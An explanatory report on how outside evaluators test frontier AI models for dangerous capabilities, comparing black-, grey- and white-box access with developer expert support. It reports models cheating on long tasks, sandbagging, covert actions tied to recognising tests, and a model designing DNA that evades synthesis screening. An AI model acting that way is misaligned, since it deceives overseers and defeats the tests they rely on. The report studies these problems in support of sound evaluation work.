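# Restricting evaluators' access to AI models with dangerous capabilities, and offering expert support instead

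## What do outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities need from a developer?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can give substantial help with severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models before release. They also invite external evaluators, which may be private or governmental organisations, to test the models. Every outsider who can use a model freely adds some risk of misuse, leaks or theft, and the model may turn out to be dangerous and is among the company's most valuable assets. A developer may therefore limit what evaluators can do with the model and offer them help from its own experts instead. Whether this exchange is reasonable depends on what evaluators need to do their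 work.

### The evaluators and the decisions they inform

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the well-known ones specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that nobody intended it to have. Irregular, a security company, covers cyberattacks, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biology.

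Governments have evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

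Evaluators' findings inform a two-stage decision, described in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The developer first asks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by substantially assisting the development of a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer has to apply safeguards, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs, to stop users from getting harmful help. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside evidence can matter at both stages, but an error at the first is especially serious because the developer never reaches the second stage if the evaluation produces a false negative, a result that reports no dangerous capability when the model has one.

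### One evaluation from agreement to report

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes most stages of a single evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had requested this limit.

An outside evaluator and the developer first agree on terms, which differ between evaluators. SecureBio insists in its published principles on choosing its own methods and controlling its own write-up. The developer sees the report before publication and may mark confidential business information for removal, but may not remove unfavourable results. METR (2026) tested the same model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

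Evaluators then need a threat scenario, an account of how someone could do harm. Developers' own assessments typically focus on weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyber operations and autonomous AI research. One of SecureBio's scenarios concerned synthetic DNA. Commercial DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, so a person who wanted a pathogen's genetic material would have to get past the screening.

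The evaluators then turn scenarios into tasks. For the DNA scenario, SecureBio asked the model to design sequences that the suppliers' screening tools would miss. This was one of three agentic evaluations, in which a model plans, writes code and uses tools over many steps. SecureBio also used four sets of difficult questions, for which it had human experts' scores, and had its own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians question the model freely. A task is more useful if it has not appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. SecureBio guards against contamination by withholding some tasks from everyone, including developers.

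A capable model can look harmless if evaluators don't draw out its best performance. This work, called elicitation, is done through prompts, tools, computing time or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). When SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and suggested how to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio decided which methods to use.

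Evaluators then need to run their tests repeatedly, because the same model can answer the same question differently. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol its questions on niche biology at least ten times. The model scored 68 per cent, about nine points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, it recovered on average 82 per cent of the original tools' performance.

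To interpret scores like these, evaluators still need to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evaluators to check the logs by hand for broken tools and interface errors, which can make a model underperform. Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Evaluators would need more than the scores to choose sensibly between those figures.

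The last step is to write a conclusion, which takes judgement. SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol reliably found a way past one commercial screening algorithm, but added that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 attack challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that the model's offensive use could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", though the attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

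Before a model is released, an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, information about it, time and engineering help. Evaluators can test some models after release without the developer's involvement, as METR has done with models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Model access

Hands-on access means the evaluator runs its own tests directly on the model and can change them as results come in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access, using terms common in the field.

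An evaluator with black-box access sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). This is enough to score the model on a thousand virology questions or to try many ways to get past its refusals.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it. Log-probabilities, for example, record how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or word fragment). If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the interface also returns log-probabilities for a text of the evaluator's choosing, the evaluator can submit the answer and multiply the token probabilities to get its likelihood directly. This covers only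 one wording, and the same advice can come in many, but it makes rare behaviour much easier to study. With fine-tuning, an evaluator can train the model briefly on relevant examples and see whether an ability appears that prompts had failed to bring out.

White-box access gives an evaluator access to all of a model's internals, including activations, the numbers passing through the network, and gradients, which show how a small change in those numbers would alter the output. An evaluator can use gradients to find the change to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, apply it, and see what the model produces. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most of the evidence that these methods find more than others do comes from models whose weights, the learned parameters, are public.

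The version of the model an evaluator gets matters as well as the depth of access. A helpful-only model, which OpenAI calls "railfree", hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the DNA task, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused outright. That refusal shows that the safeguard worked on this request, but not whether the model could have done the task. The helpful-only version did it in the large majority of attempts. This difference matters because safeguards can fail, and SecureBio asks for unprotected versions to learn what a user could do after getting around them. Turning off the filters outside the model isn't enough, because refusals learned in training remain.

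Charnock and colleagues count the helpful-only model as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. That label can mislead. A helpful-only model behind an ordinary interface reveals little of the developer's technology, but it is the most directly dangerous kind of access to give someone who would misuse it. They give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to prepare a cyberattack.

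They go on to combine model access with information and time into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only version, chain of thought, earlier training checkpoints, and filters on or off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, outline of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models of low systemic risk |
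| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Substantial: adds detailed evaluation methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to filters | Comprehensive: adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where release depends on the result |

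The levels are a proposal, and what each one includes is not settled. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2. The term "AL1 access" alone therefore doesn't make clear whether evaluators could read the model's reasoning.

### Information, time and engineering help

Evaluators need information from the developer to interpret their results. If a model fails a task, it may be incapable of it, or its system prompt may forbid the subject, and an evaluator who can read the prompt can tell which. Internal test results show where the developer has already looked and where its findings conflict with the evaluator's. Details of the safeguards help the evaluator decide where to focus its tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues go further and include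 "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of an audit. They think even the best current outside assessments fall short of what is normal in older industries.

An evaluator with little time can carry out only part of the procedure properly. In a few days it can run tests it already has, but it needs longer to build new ones, repair broken runs and try a better set of tools. The usual yardstick is twenty business days, used in both the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, and AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. In practice, evaluators get much less. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. NPR found that for GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days, cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and received four.

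Engineering help is the least discussed of the four needs and probably the easiest to meet. A modern model does much of its work inside a harness, the software that lets it run code, call tools and keep track of a long task. If an evaluator sets up the harness badly, the test results will reflect that mistake and not just the model's abilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide written for outside assessors. Evaluators also need a lot of computing power. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models.

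### Expert support

A developer that is reluctant to widen access can still offer a good deal through people. Expert support is help from the developer's staff, or from specialists it appoints, and it comes in five forms:

1. Help with elicitation and debugging. Engineers who know the model suggest prompts and settings, and find out why a run failed.
2. Running the evaluator's tests for it. The evaluator hands over its tasks, and the developer's staff run them and return the outputs. The evaluator never touches the model, but the developer sees the tasks, which is awkward for an organisation that keeps some of them secret for good reason.
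3. Briefings and documents, such as descriptions of internal tests or written answers to questions. METR received updated answers to a questionnaire about risk along with its access to GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. Attestations. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer that something is true, given in place of the underlying evidence. OpenAI has attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. For GPT-5 it also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with raising its confidence that the measurements were not misleading.
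5. Specialists who review methods. A biologist might check whether a test measures the skills that a weapon-maker would lack or merely general microbiology.

Several of these already accompany hands-on access. The dispute is over whether they can replace some of it, so that a developer may give evaluators less access to the model if it gives them more information, time and help. The answer depends partly on the evaluator's task. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from applying independent methods. Confirmation relies heavily on documents, though it may also involve repeating tests, while independent methods typically require more extensive hands-on work. Charnock and colleagues accept that richer information or log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing window, but they doubt that one kind of access can substitute for another. Their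 example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a hidden trigger, which is very hard to find from outputs alone even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

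## What does an evaluation miss without hands-on access?

A model's success at a dangerous task shows that it can do the task, but a failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluations therefore establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. No form of access removes this limit, but restricting access makes it worse, because it adds reasons why a capable model might fail and takes away the means of telling those reasons apart.

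*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full argument that evaluators need more than a model's outputs. At the time, as far as the public knew, external evaluators of the leading closed models had worked almost entirely with black-box access. An evaluator with only that access has to guess which inputs to try, because there are far too many to search. It also can't test the model separately from its filters, or find out what the model would do after someone modified it. With white-box access, it can use gradients to search for inputs that nobody would think of, such as strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

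Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research and ran no new experiment, and some of their evidence came from image classifiers. In one of their examples, researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. They needed white-box access to some model, but not to the one they attacked, so the example can be used to argue for or against giving evaluators that access. Later experiments show more clearly what each kind of access adds.

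### Refusals mistaken for inability

A model that refuses every question on a test of dangerous knowledge scores zero, even if it knows the answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how far such a score can understate what a model can do. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested gpt-oss shortly before the company published its weights. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary version scored about 0 per cent because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20 per cent. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests and for solving biology problems with a web browser, and it outscored the experts.

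This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, since the training changed several things at once. But the researchers attribute most of the improvement across their biology tests to removing refusals and using the browser, so much of the knowledge was probably in the model before that training.

A helpful-only model corrects this error, and the evaluator needs to see only its outputs. Fine-tuning access can also correct it, but takes more work. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions, but they had OpenAI's training software and expertise. If a developer offers neither kind of access, the chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal from an inability to answer, as Charnock and colleagues note. The evaluator still wouldn't know how good the withheld answer would have been.

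Refusals matter more in some fields than in others. In the same study, gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's closed model o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of them, so the researchers tested the ordinary version of o3. This result covers only two models from 2025, on practice exercises. If a model had stricter training on cyber requests, evaluators would also need a helpful-only version for cybersecurity tests.

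### Too few runs

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 times to carry out one step of an attack, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 5.8 per cent, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than that. After 500 failures with no successes, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent.

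The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Over 50 attempts, a success rate of 5.8 per cent gives a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a rate of 0.6 per cent still gives a 26 per cent chance. The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

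Evaluators can correct this error with black-box access if the developer allows enough queries and time. Log-probabilities can replace many runs when the evaluator is looking for one specific answer, but they help much less with an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

The length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On UK AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, success rates rose steadily with the budget. UK AISI found that about 8 per cent of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A small budget can also hide how fast models are improving. UK AISI measures the length of cyber task that leading models can complete, and The Decoder reports that this length doubled every 40 to 50 days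 with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

More computing doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that barely improved on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, when given a much larger token budget. It seemed to use the extra tokens unproductively. In such a case, the evaluator has to change something other than the budget.

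### Weak elicitation

The upper bounds of 5.8 and 0.6 per cent apply only to the set-up the evaluator used. A model that fails 500 times with poor tools could have almost any success rate with good ones.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, also called scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

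More runs with the original set-up would not have revealed this. They would only have made the evaluator more certain of a figure that was far too low. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of trials, 500 trials measure that rate to within about 1.9 percentage points, and 5,000 trials to within about 0.6.

Newer models may depend less on scaffolding, since developers now train them to use tools. Barnett and Thiergart thought this possible but very uncertain. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some agentic tasks, the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did.

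With time and advice, an evaluator who has only black-box access can fix a poor prompt or a badly built harness. But some capabilities don't appear under any prompt the evaluator tries. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether changing the model itself would reveal them.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The target was biology that could help someone make a weapon. Taking versions from different stages of training gave them 65 models in all. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five of the attacks only changed the input. The other six tampered with the model, for example by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The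 score was the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. These are the results for the original model and for the best version from five of the eight methods:

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
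| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only send the model inputs would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge, although fine-tuning would have shown that most of it was still there. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

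The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a stricter check, fine-tuning did at least as well as a private input attack on 60 of the 65 models. Only the team members affiliated with UK AISI could see that attack.

Fine-tuning probably recovered knowledge the model still had, rather than overstating its earlier abilities by teaching it something new. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is too little training to teach a model the subject from scratch.

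Che and colleagues also argue that tampering is useful even if attackers will only ever be able to type prompts, because it can help predict how well prompt-based attacks not yet invented will work. They predicted the success of the worst input attack from four other attacks, and the correlation rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when the four included tampering attacks.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models with hidden capabilities, including "password-locked" models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Charnock and colleagues cite this study and Che and colleagues' work as evidence that white-box methods can uncover capabilities that input-output tests miss entirely. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, with standard measures of how harmful and how capable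 a model is afterwards.

It is less clear how much of this applies to closed models. All of Che and colleagues' results come from versions of one small model, and in their main experiment they looked for knowledge they had deliberately suppressed. If the developer of a closed model says it has removed dangerous knowledge by a similar method, the study gives evaluators good reason to want fine-tuning access before believing the claim. If nobody has tried to remove the knowledge and the evaluator already has a helpful-only version, fine-tuning may uncover less.

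Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges with OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, but its scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Three further elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. The researchers caution that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model. They were modelling an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, which few external evaluators could match. Permission to fine-tune therefore doesn't by itself let an evaluator repeat what a developer can do.

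Fine-tuning is also one of the few tools that seem to work on models that underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) could not reliably identify such models, but they consistently restored the models' full performance by training them on a single correct demonstration.

### No chance to follow up a surprise

An evaluator who can only submit a fixed set of tasks and read the scores cannot adjust the next test in response to a strange result, as one with hands-on access could.

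Wallace and colleagues tested several models in practice networks where an attacker has to link many steps together. Every model scored zero, which left unclear how close they were to succeeding. When the researchers added hints, the models had some success. A model that fails alone but succeeds with a few hints may pose more risk than one that fails even with them, because a human attacker might supply the same hints.

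The researchers also looked at why the models failed. The fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't try to use its web browser in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Many failures had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, giving up on promising approaches or having trouble with tools. Better scaffolding might fix some of these faults, so an evaluator who knew about them would be more cautious about calling the model harmless.

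Limited access can also lead an evaluator to overestimate a model. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought when deciding how to count the model's cheating. An evaluator who saw only pass and fail marks could easily have mistaken the cheating for skill.

Black-box access that the evaluator controls, with full transcripts and enough time, would fix most of these problems. Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks is usually too short for this, but over a longer period the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluator tested. Some questions also need more than black-box access. For example, if a model stops halfway through an answer, an evaluator who can see the filters' responses can tell whether the model or a filter stopped it.

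### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the fullest case that evaluators need deeper access to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. Its main evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning while it worked and measured how often it acted covertly. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Evaluators can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, because they have to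 rewrite the model's reasoning and let it continue from the edited text.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it comes from a closed model. But it concerns what o3 was inclined to do, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The worry there is that a model that suspects a test will refuse or hold back. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, provides weak evidence of this. Among episodes in which the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed signs of suspecting an evaluation, 24 per cent were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent of its other episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, and it didn't always lead to caution. In one case the model remarked that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and did so.

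An evaluator first needs the raw chain of thought. Developers often show only a summary, which leaves things out. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 and found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1 per cent of the raw texts but only 2.6 per cent of the summaries. Weaker signs appeared in 53 per cent of the raw texts and 29 per cent of the summaries. *SayDo* couldn't draw firm conclusions about OpenAI's models because they returned their reasoning too rarely.

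Even the raw text can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted 11.0 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

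Apollo says that evaluators without access to a model's activations can miss signs that it knows it is being tested. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which methods that read the model's internals found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent. It is hard to know whether the internal methods are right, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised.

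To provide that record, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and in 14.8 per cent of answers to messages from real users. It appeared in only 5 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the model was mainly recognising exam-style questions.

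The researchers then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tried ten probes (simple classifiers that read activations), 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the sign reliably, although the researchers consider this a fairly easy case because the cues were conspicuous. The test covered only one model and used an artificial signal, but an evaluator with full white-box access can't yet count on catching unspoken awareness in a particular conversation.

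White-box access has another use that doesn't depend on catching each case. An evaluator can suppress the activations associated with being tested, a technique called steering, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and, according to Apollo, saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found evaluation awareness across 37 open models and showed that steering could change it. One weakness of steering is that models can learn to notice it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera fine-tuned seven models to do so, and the best noticed 95.5 per cent of the time. The training didn't help the models resist steering and even made them easier to steer.

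Many of these results come from open models, some of them small. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) covers models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether its method of reducing evaluation awareness would work on the largest models. The effect of editing a model's reasoning also varies in size. Removing test-related reasoning nearly doubled o3's covert actions, but Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

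The evidence supports routinely giving evaluators the raw chain of thought, and letting them use steering when they are testing how a model is inclined to behave. Apollo goes further and concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

### What black-box tests already find

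Black-box access, with a helpful-only model and visible reasoning, is arguably enough for most purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages, including lower risk than deeper access and results that show how the system would behave in practice. White-box results may not show this, because a model with altered activations can do things that no user could make it do. An evaluator who relied on such tests might report a danger that doesn't exist outside the laboratory.

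What an evaluation misses also depends on who is likely to misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get out of the model. Most people who want to misuse a closed model can reach it only through the public interface, with its refusals and filters. An evaluator with a helpful-only version already has more freedom than these people do. This argument fails if someone steals the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because attackers could then modify the model.

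Recent black-box tests have also found a great deal, including SecureBio's DNA-screening result. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which take a human expert up to 12 hours, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI could no longer find the limits of the models' abilities because its tasks were too short, so it needed harder tasks more than it needed access to gradients.

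If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the capability, whatever access the evaluator had. Deeper access matters most when a model has failed and someone intends to rely on that result, especially if the developer says it has removed the dangerous knowledge or the model is close to a threshold. Casper and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of no dangerous capability is much stronger evidence after 500 runs on a helpful-only version that the evaluator was free to fine-tune than after 50 runs on a model that refuses.

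## Which parts of hands-on access can expert support replace?

Without hands-on access, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for inability, run too few tests, fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, or have no way to follow up on a surprising result. The developer's experts can fix some of these problems. They also know things that an evaluator would struggle to discover by testing, such as how they trained the model.

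### The case for compensation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests instead of running their own. For example, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for those experiments. OpenAI concluded that independent tests would probably have revealed little about the worst case, and that outsiders could contribute more by checking its methods and results. It hopes to use this approach again if "access or infrastructure needs" make outside testing impractical, or if no outside test exists yet.

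The example supports only part of that hope. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, and it names cost and expertise as the obstacles, not secrecy. A developer that restricts access because it doesn't want outsiders to handle a closed model also needs to argue that its help is worth as much to the evaluator as the access it withholds.

One clear advantage of expert support over access is that it can begin before there is a finished model to test. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports METR's warning that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model, because those risks also arise from use inside the company and from theft of the weights. Briefings during training could have given an earlier warning.

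The Frontier Model Forum takes a more cautious position than OpenAI. It says that for an assessment to be effective, evaluators need relevant documents, test results and "sometimes controlled model interaction". It also says that developers should provide only the minimum information necessary and protect their training data and weights, and that evaluators should show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it. The Forum argues for limiting access, but it never proposes that a developer's help should make up for access it withholds. When it discusses sharing expertise, it describes outside biologists and security specialists filling gaps in the developer's own team.

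### Confirming the developer's tests

How much hands-on access expert support can replace depends on whether the evaluator is confirming the developer's work or testing the model by independent methods. The Forum divides confirmation into replication, methodology review and holistic review.

In replication, the evaluator reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules, usually concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can expose bugs in the original test, biased scoring, or results that depend on the exact wording of the prompt. But the evaluator may need complete documentation and a nearly identical version of the model, so replication itself requires access.

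A methodology review requires only documents. The reviewer checks whether each test measures the right skill (a hacking exercise, for example, might test puzzle-solving more than real attacks), whether the set of tests leaves gaps, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch errors that appear only when the tests run. Suppose a developer's documents give the model two hours for each task, but a typo in the software cuts it off after two minutes. Someone who read only the documents would miss the error, but anyone who ran the test or read the logs would notice it.

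A holistic review follows the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, so it can catch a developer treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe what a developer intended to build, which may differ from what it operates, and that reviewers who can't test the system won't match dedicated attackers at finding new ways to exploit it.

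The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far below a dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might benefit from independent testing as well. But it is hard to know which models are far below a threshold. If the developer's own tests decide this, a false negative will put a dangerous model into the group that gets the least independent testing. The rule is safer if the developer also has evidence that doesn't depend on those tests, such as independent measurements of the model's general abilities.

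The Forum is also vague about what independent testing requires, saying that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be sufficient, and that a version with limited safety training may be helpful. This understates the need for such a version in biology, where the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored about zero on questions it could answer once researchers had trained it not to refuse.

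### Help with elicitation and debugging

A developer can begin by giving the evaluator written advice, as OpenAI did with its harness guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator follows the advice to set up its software, tries a few tasks and sends any failures it can't explain to the developer's engineers, who look for the cause. Perhaps a tool expects commands in a different format. The evaluator then fixes the problem and reruns the tasks.

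Expert advice on running a model can greatly reduce the error from weak elicitation, which was enormous when GPT-4 Turbo was tested on buffer overflows. But this advice only makes access more productive, so an evaluator with no access gets almost nothing from it.

The evaluator also needs access to check whether the advice is good. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it compared its own harness with Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding work. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness, but its preliminary estimate with Codex was less than an hour. The comparison is imperfect because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. Even so, an evaluator that had to rely on the developer's harness would have seriously underestimated the model.

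Debugging depends less on direct access, because much of it consists of reading logs. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some failed because METR's own tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. A developer could run the tests and hand over the logs, but someone who knows the tasks well would still have to read them.

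### Tests run by the developer's staff

If an evaluator is not allowed to use the model at all, the developer's staff can run the evaluator's tests, following a written specification of the model version, tools, token budget and number of runs. The evaluator then scores the outputs and decides whether to ask for another round.

Expert support can completely replace hands-on access for a test whose details the evaluator can settle in advance. Five hundred failed runs give the same statistical bound on the model's success rate, whoever starts them. The developer's staff can use a helpful-only version of the model that the developer would never let outsiders handle, and they can fine-tune the model or search its internals to the evaluator's specification. In principle, an evaluator could learn more through the developer's staff than through the black-box access that most evaluators get.

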